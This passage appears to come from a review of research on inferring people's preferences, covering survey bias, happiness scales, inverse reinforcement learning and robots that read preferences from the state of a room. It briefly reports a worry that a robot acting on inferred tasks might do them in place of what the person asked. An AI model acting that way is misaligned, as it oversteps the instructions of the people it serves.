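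The 83% figure also depends on the scenarios. If one job paid more, left more time for sleep and was more enjoyable, nearly everyone would give matching answers. Some of the Denver patients were asked to choose between leaving a legacy and earning more three times, with a different income each time. About 12% gave conflicting answers at any one income, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. So some people who seem to choose whatever makes them happiest would give up happiness for enough money. This fits Hausman's view of preference better than the view that people only pursue their own happiness, though happiness was easily the best single predictor of their choices.

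### Correcting hypothetical answers

None of these respondents had to take the job they picked. People often say they would buy something and then don't when the purchase is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013), in *Do Hypothetical Choices and Non-Choice Ratings Reveal Preferences?*, measured this bias and tried to correct it. Their 365 participants came in the mid-afternoon, when people are usually hungry, and considered 189 snacks at 25 or 75 cents each. They then had to wait 30 minutes and could eat only what the experiment provided. One group made real decisions about every snack at both prices, and the experimenters carried out one of these decisions, picked at random. Other groups said whether they would buy each snack, or rated how much they liked it, how healthy or tempting it was, or how others would view the purchase. Each participant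 did only one task, so that one kind of answer couldn't affect another.

Participants bought the snack in 24.0% of the real decisions and said they would buy it in 30.9% of the hypothetical ones. Real purchases were 7.5 percentage points lower at 75 cents than at 25 cents, but the hypothetical answers implied a drop nearly twice as large. Each real decision had only a 1 in 378 chance of counting, but this probably didn't make those participants careless. When the experimenters raised the chance to one in five for a few decisions, people bought about as often.

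Still, the snacks that more people said they would buy were generally the ones that more people did buy. Bernheim and colleagues therefore used the answers as raw material for a prediction. Suppose a shop has only ever sold its snacks at 25 cents and wants to know what would happen at 75. The method has three steps:

1. Compare the snacks at 25 cents, and find out how real purchases vary with the ratings and hypothetical answers.
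2. Collect ratings and hypothetical answers for the same snacks at 75 cents.
3. Use the relationship from step 1 to turn these into predicted purchases.

Suppose the correction used only one kind of answer. Each extra 10 percentage points in the share of people who say they would buy a snack at 25 cents might go with an extra 5 points in the share who actually do. If the higher price then cuts the share who say they would buy crisps from 40% to 26%, the method predicts that the share who actually buy them will fall by 7 points. The actual model could draw on all the ratings and hypothetical answers, with the same sort of penalty that Smith and colleagues used to discard most of the activity in their brain scans.

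Its estimate of the average effect was about 8% too high for a price rise and 15% too low for a price cut. This was much better than taking the hypothetical answers at face value. Overall it did about as well as predictions based on people's real responses to both prices for other snacks, data the shop in the example wouldn't have. Changing the hypothetical question helped less. Warning people to take it seriously, for instance, brought no clear improvement. Asking what others of the same sex would buy did somewhat better but was still a poor guide.

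The method assumes that a relationship found by comparing snacks also holds when the price changes. That assumption could fail if people exaggerate their thrift more than their tastes. They might honestly say which crisps they like but claim to care about 50 cents when they don't. Ratings can help if they reflect the source of the exaggeration, such as a wish to look sensible. The method also predicts everything people would buy, including snacks they would buy only because they can't resist them.

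For the man with pneumonia, researchers could compare what other patients say about imagined illnesses with what comparable patients decide when they are ill. But this would only estimate how many patients like him want antibiotics.

### Which group is happier?

Happiness surveys often offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers either assign numbers to the answers and compare group averages, or fit a statistical model to the answers. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that such answers can almost never establish which group is happier on average.

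Each answer covers a range of happiness. Suppose we could measure happiness from 0 to 10, and residents of two towns, Easton and Weston, answered as follows.

| Answer | Range of happiness | Easton: share and actual happiness | Weston: share and actual happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | below 4 | 20%, at 1 | 30%, at 3 |
| Pretty happy | 4 to just under 7 | 50%, at 4 | 50%, at 6 |
| Very happy | 7 or more | 30%, at 7 | 20%, at 9 |

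Weston's average happiness is 5.7 and Easton's is 4.3. Yet Easton looks happier in the survey, because more of its residents say they are very happy and fewer say they are not too happy. Any scoring that gives happier answers higher scores will put Easton ahead. Bond and Lang (2015) stressed in a talk on an early version of their paper that this problem arises even when everyone uses the same boundaries between answers, as everyone does in this example.

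Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in Easton, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in Weston. Easton is ahead. Now replace each person's happiness h with exp(h). Everyone keeps the same place in the ranking and gives the same answer to the survey, so the survey can't tell us which scale is right. But the average of exp(h) is

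exp(mean + variance / 2)

which is about 4.5 for Easton and 6.9 for Weston. The order of the towns has reversed because the new scale stretches the top, where Weston has more people. If the town with the higher mean also had the larger spread, replacing h with -exp(-h) could reverse the order by stretching the bottom. With bell curves, the order is safe from every such change only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

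Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups by happiness without assumptions about the shape of its distribution. In a companion paper, they assumed that happiness follows a bell curve in every group on some common scale, and tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way. They rejected the hypothesis that they did wherever the data allowed a test. So two towns may give different answers partly because their residents mean different things by "very happy".

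Some possible reversals are implausible, however. In the example with bell curves, reversing the order requires a scale on which each step up adds at least 38% more happiness than the step before. If Easton's mean were 2 instead of 1, each step would have to add nearly seven times as much as the one before. Arithmetic alone can't rule out such a scale, but few people would believe it. Whether to take a reversal seriously depends on how far the true scale could plausibly differ from the one researchers assume, and two replies to Bond and Lang offer other evidence about this.

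Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer's *Happy Times* (2023) uses the time people take to answer. Someone whose happiness is close to the boundary between two answers should hesitate, as people do between options they like about equally. In the table, Easton's very happy residents are right at the boundary and should answer slowly, while Weston's should answer quickly. Response times can therefore show how happiness is distributed among people who give the same answer, if researchers account for some people being slower at everything. Liu and Netzer found the expected pattern in an online survey. Their data contradicted the usual assumptions about the distribution in some cases, but on the whole supported the direction of the conventional results.

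In a 2022 paper, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries to see what they did after rating their lives. The lower people's ratings were, the more likely they were to leave their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This is hard to explain if the ratings are arbitrary numbers, and it makes extreme stretching of the scale less plausible.

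But a straight line is evidence that the steps on the scale are equal only if the chance of leaving falls by the same amount with each equal increase in happiness. Suppose the step from 8 to 9 stands for twice as large an increase in happiness as the step from 4 to 5, but people at 8 need twice as large an increase as people at 4 to become one percentage point less likely to leave. The line would still be straight. An employer could use the ratings to predict who will quit without assuming that the steps are equal, but a government comparing the average happiness of two towns would need an assumption about the scale.

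## Inferring goals from behaviour nobody arranged

People also learn what others want by watching them, and they start before they can talk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants animations of a round character that could approach a square or a triangle. In the first experiment, a barrier fell in its way each time. To reach the square, the character jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To reach the triangle, it jumped a medium barrier but turned back at a high one. It reached both goals equally often, and all the jumps took the same time. The character then stood between them on level ground, and the infants watched it go to one or the other.

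Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. On average, the infants looked for 28.4 seconds when the character went to the square and 21.8 seconds when it went to the triangle, so they seem to have expected it to choose the triangle, which it had worked harder for. They might have learned only that the character travels farther or faster for some goals than for others, so Liu and colleagues controlled for distance and speed by replacing the barriers with ramps of different steepness. The character still had to go higher for the triangle, so a third experiment used gaps of different widths that required no climbing. In both experiments, the infants looked longer when the character chose the square. Looking time is indirect evidence, and the researchers had not predicted which event the infants would look at longer in the first experiment. They did predict it in the other two,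 and they registered their plan for the third in advance.

Liu and colleagues explain the inference with a simple utility function, the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there. Suppose the three barriers cost 1, 2 and 3, and turning back is worth 0. If a character jumps the low barrier for the square but refuses the medium one, the square's reward must be between 1 and 2, with the refusal setting the upper limit. If it jumps the medium barrier for the triangle but refuses the high one, the triangle's reward must be between 2 and 3. An observer who knows the costs can learn roughly how much the character values each goal, although the experiments show only that infants get the order right.

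To make this inference, the observer must assume that the character avoids needless effort. Infants seem to assume this. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked longer when a character took the harder of two ways to the same goal. The drawback of an action can also be something other than physical effort, such as danger. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of how infants understand danger, gives the example of a parent who chases a child along the edge of a cliff. We infer how much the child's safety matters to the parent from the danger the parent accepts.

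### From behaviour to a reward function

Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. The inverse problem starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Suppose we can see the trips of the coffee-fetching robot but don't know its rewards. We could proceed as follows:

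1. List the states (office, café, machine), the actions available in each, and the transitions. The transitions give the state that each action leads to, or the probability of each possible state if chance plays a part.
2. Propose a reward function, such as the earlier one of -1 for each minute of travel, 10 for a cup from the café and 5 for one from the machine.
3. Work out how an agent with these rewards would behave. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ if later rewards count for less. The café trip totals 6 and the machine trip 4, as before, so the logistic formula predicts that the robot will go to the café 88% of the time.
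4. Score the proposal by the probability it gives to what the robot actually did. If the robot went to the café on the first nine trips and to the machine on the tenth, that probability is 0.88 multiplied by itself nine times and then by 0.12, or about 0.04.
5. Change the reward function and repeat. If a cup from the café is worth only 6, the café trip totals 2, and the probability of the same ten trips is about nine million times lower.

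A gap of about 2.2 between the two totals gives the best score. If each minute of travel subtracts 1 from a total, the café's coffee is worth about 5.2 more than the machine's, because the café is three minutes farther away. But a robot that disliked travel more and liked the café's coffee more would make the same trips.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh's course slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. In every state, the agent's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every policy is then optimal, so researchers add a second requirement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture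 from the Indian Institute of Science, classes Ng and Russell's method as a maximum-margin method. Such methods are used to choose rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This narrows the choice, but an agent's real reward need not have a wide margin.

An algorithm may not need to learn an expert's reward to copy the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that reward, even if it never recovers the reward.

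Drivers don't always take the best route, so a method that assumes perfect behaviour fits their records poorly. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a noisy model instead. In its simplest form, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so better routes are more likely and equally good ones are equally likely. "Maximum entropy" refers to choosing the most random distribution over routes that still matches chosen averages in the data, such as how much motorway people use. The same researchers fitted a model of this kind to over 100,000 miles driven by more than 25 taxi drivers and, in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip. Nobody had arranged these drivers' choices, but the road map showed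 which alternatives they had.

Economists had developed the same model separately, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the utility of each action varies at random, as in the logistic formula for tea and coffee. In the computer scientists' version, the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two agents behave identically, given suitable units. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether someone's tastes vary from moment to moment or she likes acting unpredictably.

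### Temptation and false beliefs

Random noise poorly describes the behaviour of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as evidence that she wants to smoke may predict her behaviour well but still get her preferences wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation, two systematic departures from good planning.

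To represent temptation, they divide the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. This hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's ranking as an outcome gets closer. In their main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. Suppose the café has a utility of 12 and donuts have a utility of 6. The café is seven minutes away, and the donut shop is on the same road, five minutes away. Another branch of the donut shop, on a different road, is four minutes away. With k equal to 1 and time in minutes, the café is worth 12 / 8 = 1.5 when she sets out and donuts from the nearer branch are worth 6 / 5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, donuts are worth 6, while the café, still two minutes away, is worth 12 / 3 = 4, so she goes in.

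Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has the same preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If that route takes eight minutes, the café is worth 12 / 9, or about 1.3, when she sets out, which is still more than the nearer donuts are worth.

Alice's route shows that she prefers the café, even though she ate donuts, provided that her discounting is known and she knew about the nearer branch. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to that branch. An observer who records only where she eats will wrongly conclude that she prefers donuts. With these distances and this discounting, her route fits any utility for the café between 9.6 and 18. Below 9.6 she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and above 18 she would have walked past the donuts.

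The observer usually knows neither of these things, so the model estimates utilities, beliefs, the strength of discounting and the amount of noise together. It starts with a range of possible agents and gives more weight to those that would probably have taken the observed route. Often several explanations remain, with different weights. For example, if Beth's longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

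Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips to the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's. Others saw a single route without this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, suggesting, for example, that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch or preferred the donuts at the farther one. The model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

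In the last experiment, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people thought it did. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but an even split is within their 7-point margin of error. The result is therefore weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café, but better evidence that they don't simply count meals, since counting would favour donuts. A version of the model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

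Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove the model is right, because Alice is fictional and has no actual preferences to check it against. Evans and colleagues say the field needs other standards. Their model can find only the kinds of error they built into it, so inferring preferences is harder when nobody has described the agent's errors.

### Many rewards, the same behaviour

An agent that makes no mistakes still leaves its reward open. Give each state any number you like, called its potential and written Φ. Then replace the reward r for each step with

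r' = r + γΦ(next state) - Φ(state)

An agent with reward r' behaves exactly like one with reward r, because leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it. The first step adds γΦ(second state) - Φ(first state). The second step is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(third state) - γΦ(second state), and the terms for the second state cancel. The same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero once the episode ends, only -Φ(first state) remains. This is the same for every path from that starting point, so the ranking of paths doesn't change.

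Suppose a woman goes for a walk every evening. From home, the left road leads to a park and the right road to a café, and the walk ends when she reaches either one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 for the park and 0 for home and the café. The two rewards are as follows.

| Step | Reward r | Reward r' |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the left road | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 - 0 = 9 |
| Taking the right road | 0 | 0 |
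| Spending time in the park | 10 | 10 + 0 - 10 = 0 |
| Spending time in the café | 5 | 5 |

With r, going left totals 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right totals 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With r', going left totals 9 + 0 = 9 and going right still totals 4.5. So she goes left with either reward, or on about 99% of evenings if her choices are noisy and follow the logistic formula. But with r she loves the park, while with r' she loves the left road and doesn't care about the park.

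According to a theorem in Kang's lecture note, if the transitions and the discount factor are known in the maximum-entropy model, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by a potential in this way. More data of the same kind can't reduce this ambiguity, because it would remain even if we knew the policy perfectly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that we can construct one of the equivalent rewards without any theory of what the agent wants, by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the woman, that is about -0.01 for going left and -4.5 for going right. This amounts to assuming that she likes doing whatever she usually does. A reward built this way fits the behaviour of any agent that takes every action at least occasionally, so a perfect fit is no evidence that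 we have found what the agent cares about.

### When the roads change

Suppose roadworks divert both roads, so that the left one leads to the café and the right one to the park. With r, going right totals 9 and going left totals 4.5, so she should go right. With r', going left totals 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5 and going right totals 0. A navigation app that had inferred r' from her walks would therefore send her to the café, even though she prefers the park.

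The app makes this mistake because it attached the 9 to the left road. If it had attached the 9 to going from home to the park, the bonus would have moved to the right road after the diversion, and r' would still have given the correct advice. But as long as the left road was the only way to the park, no one could tell from her walks which description was correct. The bystander at the market had the same problem with the woman's oranges, which could be sorted by kind or by freshness.

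The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, all the equivalent rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, even if nobody has followed either. The exact reward matters when the transitions or the discount factor change, and people often want to recover a reward for use in those cases.

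Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state, often by setting the reward of doing nothing to zero. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true for behaviour under the old transitions, but the normalisation can lead to wrong predictions under new ones. Suppose we set the rewards of taking the right road, being in the park and being in the café all to zero. The only reward that then fits the woman's walks is 4.5 for taking the left road, so we would predict that she goes to the café after the diversion. We can reliably predict what she'll do under new transitions only if the rewards we fix are correct.

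We could instead assume that rewards depend only on the state. This rules out r', since both roads start from home, and implies that the park is worth 5 more than the café, in units set by the noise in her choices. But the assumption would misdescribe someone who takes the left road for its shade. Kang also shows that it isn't always enough. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method meant to recover rewards that carry over to new settings, needs three conditions besides this one, including that chance plays no part in the transitions.

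A simpler remedy, where it is available, is to watch the woman after the diversion. If she starts going right, r' is wrong.

### Acting without knowing which reward is right

If nobody can collect more evidence, an app could give advice that works tolerably well whichever reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method for this. They consider every reward that fits the evidence and choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards. Most existing methods pick one reward that fits and act as if it were the true one.

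Suppose r and r' are the only candidate rewards for the woman's walk after the diversion. Always going left loses 4.5 if r is true and nothing if r' is true. Always going right loses nothing if r is true and 13.5 if r' is true. The policy with the smallest worst-case average loss is to go right on a quarter of evenings, chosen at random, which loses about 3.4 on average under either reward. If she loves the park, this policy still sends her the wrong way three times out of four. The method limits the loss from not knowing her reward, but it doesn't make the right decision more likely.

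Lazzati and Metelli tested their algorithm on a simulated person who values three kinds of object on a road. The task was to estimate how much more she would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The algorithm received one demonstration of behaviour and five comparisons. The rewards that fitted this evidence implied differences anywhere from -0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

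The midpoint halves the worst possible error, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of evidence didn't establish which policy she preferred. The algorithm usefully reports this uncertainty, so a company choosing between the policies would learn that it needed more evidence. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, which depends on correctly modelling how her behaviour and comparisons relate to her reward.

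### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

In the example of the walk, we knew where the roads led but not what the woman wanted. An observer can also know exactly what an agent wants and still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new situation, because its beliefs about that situation are unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict in this case. Their main results rest on three assumptions:

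- The agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and it takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- In the familiar environment, its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function and has data on what happens after every possible decision in that environment.

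The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. Out of 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all 40 and treatment B for 20. Now the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

A looks better, but the data cover only the 40 patients who had good blood pressure anyway. The other 60 may differ in ways that nobody recorded, and the system may believe anything about how they would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. If it believes that B would work for all 60 and A for none, it expects 80 successes from B and 40 from A. If it believes the reverse, it expects 100 from A and 20 from B. The expected advantage of A over B, as a share of patients, can therefore be anywhere from -0.4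 to 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even though the system is competent and its goal is known.

The prediction improves if the new situation resembles what usually happened before. Keep the same success rates, but let a share s of patients have good blood pressure without the drug. The lowest possible advantage of A is then

s - (s / 2 + 1 - s) = 1.5s - 1

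This is positive when s is more than two thirds, so with 70 such patients out of 100, the observer could be sure the system would choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that it is exact. Whenever the condition fails for a decision, some set of beliefs fits all the data and makes that decision the best one.

If the system's only information is that something unspecified about blood pressure has changed, the advantage could be anywhere from -1 to 1 whatever the data, so the observer can predict nothing. Evidence from several environments can narrow the range. For example, data from a clinic that had already given its patients the second drug would show how the other 60 respond.

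Real systems won't meet the assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues calculate what happens if the system's beliefs about the familiar environment are slightly wrong. If the error is at most 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the range for A's advantage widens to between -0.55 and 0.88. They also consider a system that has learned to pursue something slightly different from the utility the observer sees. If at least 90% of the patients who do well by the observer's measure also do well by the system's own, the range is no wider than -0.64 to 0.82. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, the range is again -1 to 1.

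Bellot and colleagues derive these limits mathematically and don't test them on a real AI system. The limits apply to an observer who relies only on behaviour and its consequences. An observer who also knows something about the causes involved can narrow them, for example by knowing that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once age is taken into account. But most observers have less information than Bellot and colleagues assume, since they have to infer the agent's utility as well as its beliefs, and may have seen only some of its decisions.

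## Inferring preferences from the state in which someone left the world

A cleaner who starts work in a stranger's house can infer some of the owner's preferences without having seen the owner make any decisions. If people have walked past a fragile vase in the hall for years and it is still unbroken, she can guess that the owner wants it to stay that way.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that robots could infer people's preferences from the state in which they left the world. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. People easily forget such preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. But Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase would probably be broken if she had been careless. The robot can therefore infer that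 she wants it intact without having seen her do anything. It can't infer whether she likes walking on the carpet, because in this example the room would look the same either way.

### Simulating the past

The algorithm borrows its noisy model of behaviour from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. There the observer sees the actions. Here the robot sees only the state they led to, so it has to consider everything Alice might have done:

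1. Guess Alice's reward, as a weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. Work out how she would probably have acted with that reward.
3. Take all the pasts that end in the room as the robot found it, and weight each by its probability.
4. Compare the features in those pasts with the features that the guessed reward would normally produce. If Alice would normally have broken the vase, but it is intact, make the weight on broken vases more negative.
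5. Repeat until no change in the weights makes the present state more probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has crossed the room five times. Each time she could take a safe route or an equally short one that knocks over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the vase has a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of surviving all five crossings. If she does care, she takes the safe route 98% of the time, and the vase has about a 90% chance of surviving. An intact vase is therefore about 29 times more likely if she cares. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely, and then sees the vase intact, should be 97% sure that she cares. If she had crossed only once, it should be 66% sure.

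The real algorithm adjusts weights instead of comparing two fixed hypotheses. In this example, a larger penalty for broken vases would always make the intact vase slightly more probable, so the weight would never stop growing. Shah and colleagues prevent this by assuming in advance that very large weights are unlikely.

### Five tests on small grids

The inferred reward is usually highest in the present state, so a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore added it to a reward for following the instruction, such as reaching the purple door. They compared their method with three others. One robot only followed the instruction. Another also received a penalty for any change in the features of the room, and a third received one for making states of the room harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In these tests, the robot that simulated the past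 was told where Alice had started.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction mentions the train | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
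| Batteries, instruction mentions only the door | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the second test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the robot received no instruction. It found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and picked more.

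The train in the battery tests stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries and has one left. Both penalties discourage a robot from using the last battery, but the robot that simulated the past inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain why she used one up. That mistake did no harm in this test, though it could in a house where someone needs the batteries for a torch. Shah and colleagues are also unsure whether a robot should take on tasks it has inferred, because it might do them instead of what Alice asked.

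In the last test, the vase was on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. It would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it, so its survival was no evidence about her preference. The robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked over the vase.

Oddly, the robot spared this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider pasts in which she began at the purple door and the shortest route would have broken the vase. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she crossed the room once, with an even chance that the vase was in her way. The vase has a 75% chance of surviving if she doesn't care about it and a 99% chance if she does, so the robot should be 57% sure that she cares. Shah and colleagues see this as a benefit of considering more varied pasts, but those extra pasts never happened.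 The same reasoning would protect a cracked flowerpot that Alice had never gone near and would happily throw away. A general assumption that people want to keep their vases would be a better reason to walk round this one.

### What the robot must already know

To get the figure of 1/32, the robot must know that vases break when someone walks into them and don't mend themselves. More generally, it needs to know the transitions, including those Alice has no part in. Otherwise it can't separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway, and it might conclude, for instance, that she had carefully put the toy train at one particular point on its track. It can't learn the transitions from a single state, because a single state contains no changes.

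Shah and colleagues also chose the features by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain why a more flexible reward would not work. An algorithm that could choose any reward might give 1 to the present state and 0 to every other state. That reward explains the present state very well, but a robot trained with it would learn only to leave everything alone.

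The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, as with the single crossing. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, since the vase has apparently survived even more crossings. But it underestimates her interest in apples, because someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

Other preferences leave no such trace. We want the air to contain oxygen, but nobody arranged for that, so this method would never infer the preference. Lindner and colleagues add the case of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. At most, the mess puts an upper limit on how much he values a tidy room compared with whatever he did with his time. If Bob shares the room, its state depends on several people who may want different things, but the algorithm assumes there is only one person.

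### From grids to moving bodies and real shelves

On a small grid, a computer can go through every possible past. Lindner and colleagues replaced this with neural networks that simulate backwards from the observed state, one step at a time. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to choose them. The method still needs a simulator to supply the transitions.

They tested the algorithm on simulated bodies, including a two-legged runner called the cheetah. From a single state of the cheetah running forwards, the algorithm learned a reward that produced running that scored 4,591 on average, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 13,236. A cruder method, which rewarded the cheetah for staying similar to the observed state, scored 6,466. Each average comes from three runs and the results vary a lot, but the crude method was clearly better for running backwards. Simulating the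 past mattered more for harder skills. When the observed state showed the cheetah balancing on its front leg, only the full algorithm came close to reproducing the skill, judging from videos, and the crude method produced nothing like it.

These states included the speed of every joint, so they were more like a snapshot of a body in motion than a room that someone has left. The results show that the computation can work without a small grid, but they add little evidence about human preferences.

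*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar inference much faster. An observer sees one snapshot of an agent on its way somewhere and has to infer its goal. For example, an agent standing next to a green key may want the blue gem behind the green door. An earlier algorithm generated over 300,000 random paths per goal and discarded those that missed the agent's position. The new algorithm starts at that position and works backwards, as graphics software traces light from the camera back to the lamp, and needs about ten paths. The model's conclusions matched people's in three studies, so it is a good account of how people read snapshots, though people can be wrong about what someone wants.

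The best evidence on real people's arrangements comes from a different kind of method. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) had 72 online workers each make six arrangements of household objects in virtual fridges, pantries, cabinets and other furniture. Some objects were then removed from one arrangement, and a model had to put them back where that person had placed them. The best model, which used the language model GPT-4, was given the person's other five arrangements and what remained on the shelves. It chose the right place for 59% of the objects. A model given only what remained on the shelves got 37% right in familiar kinds of furniture and 31% in new kinds.

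This comparison exaggerates the value of the earlier arrangements, because the second model had no language model to supply common sense. Two other models without a language model, which saw the earlier arrangements but not the current shelves, got only 28% right. Matching the exact shelf is also a strict test, since someone may want all the mugs together but not care which shelf they are on. Of the 108 people who judged the results, between 38% and 61%, depending on the furniture, thought the best model had matched the person's preferences perfectly.

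None of these models simulates how the objects got there, and placing an object correctly doesn't show why someone wants it there. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind household arrangements: practical use of space, habit, keeping similar things together, and common sense. A mug beside the kettle could fit all four. If the owner moves the kettle, a robot needs to know which one applies to decide whether to move the mug.

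Even robots that can watch people act have trouble inferring their preferences. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed language models three demonstrations by a simulated user, gave them a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple", and counted the edits needed to correct each model's plan. For preferences about storing and handling things, GPT-5.5's plans needed an average of 0.14 edits when it was told the preference, 2.41 when it had to infer and state the preference before planning, and 6.07 when it planned directly from the demonstrations. GPT-5.5 had exact written records of every action, which a robot wouldn't have if it entered a room after the person had left.

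### Is an untrodden carpet a choice?

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet has no marks on it. People must have avoided walking there, so the robot should probably keep off too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this example, along with a row of shoes that someone has lined up at the door. They propose to treat every such clue, and every kind of feedback people give robots, as a choice from a set of options that may never have been spelled out. An observer specifies the options and the behaviour that each one stands for. As in the maximum-entropy model, the probability that the person picks option c is proportional to

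exp(β · reward of the behaviour that c stands for)

where β is larger for people who choose more reliably. If someone switches a robot off, for example, her other option was to do nothing. The robot can infer that she preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. If she says "Do not go into the water", the options are all the things she could have said. A robot that stood still would obey her literally, but if she had wanted that, she would have said so.

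Researchers still use this framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off. *MAVRL* (2026), which cites the framework, reports that combining several kinds of feedback recovers rewards better. The state of the world has received less attention. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* doesn't include it, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists it among the kinds of feedback that researchers have explored in isolation.

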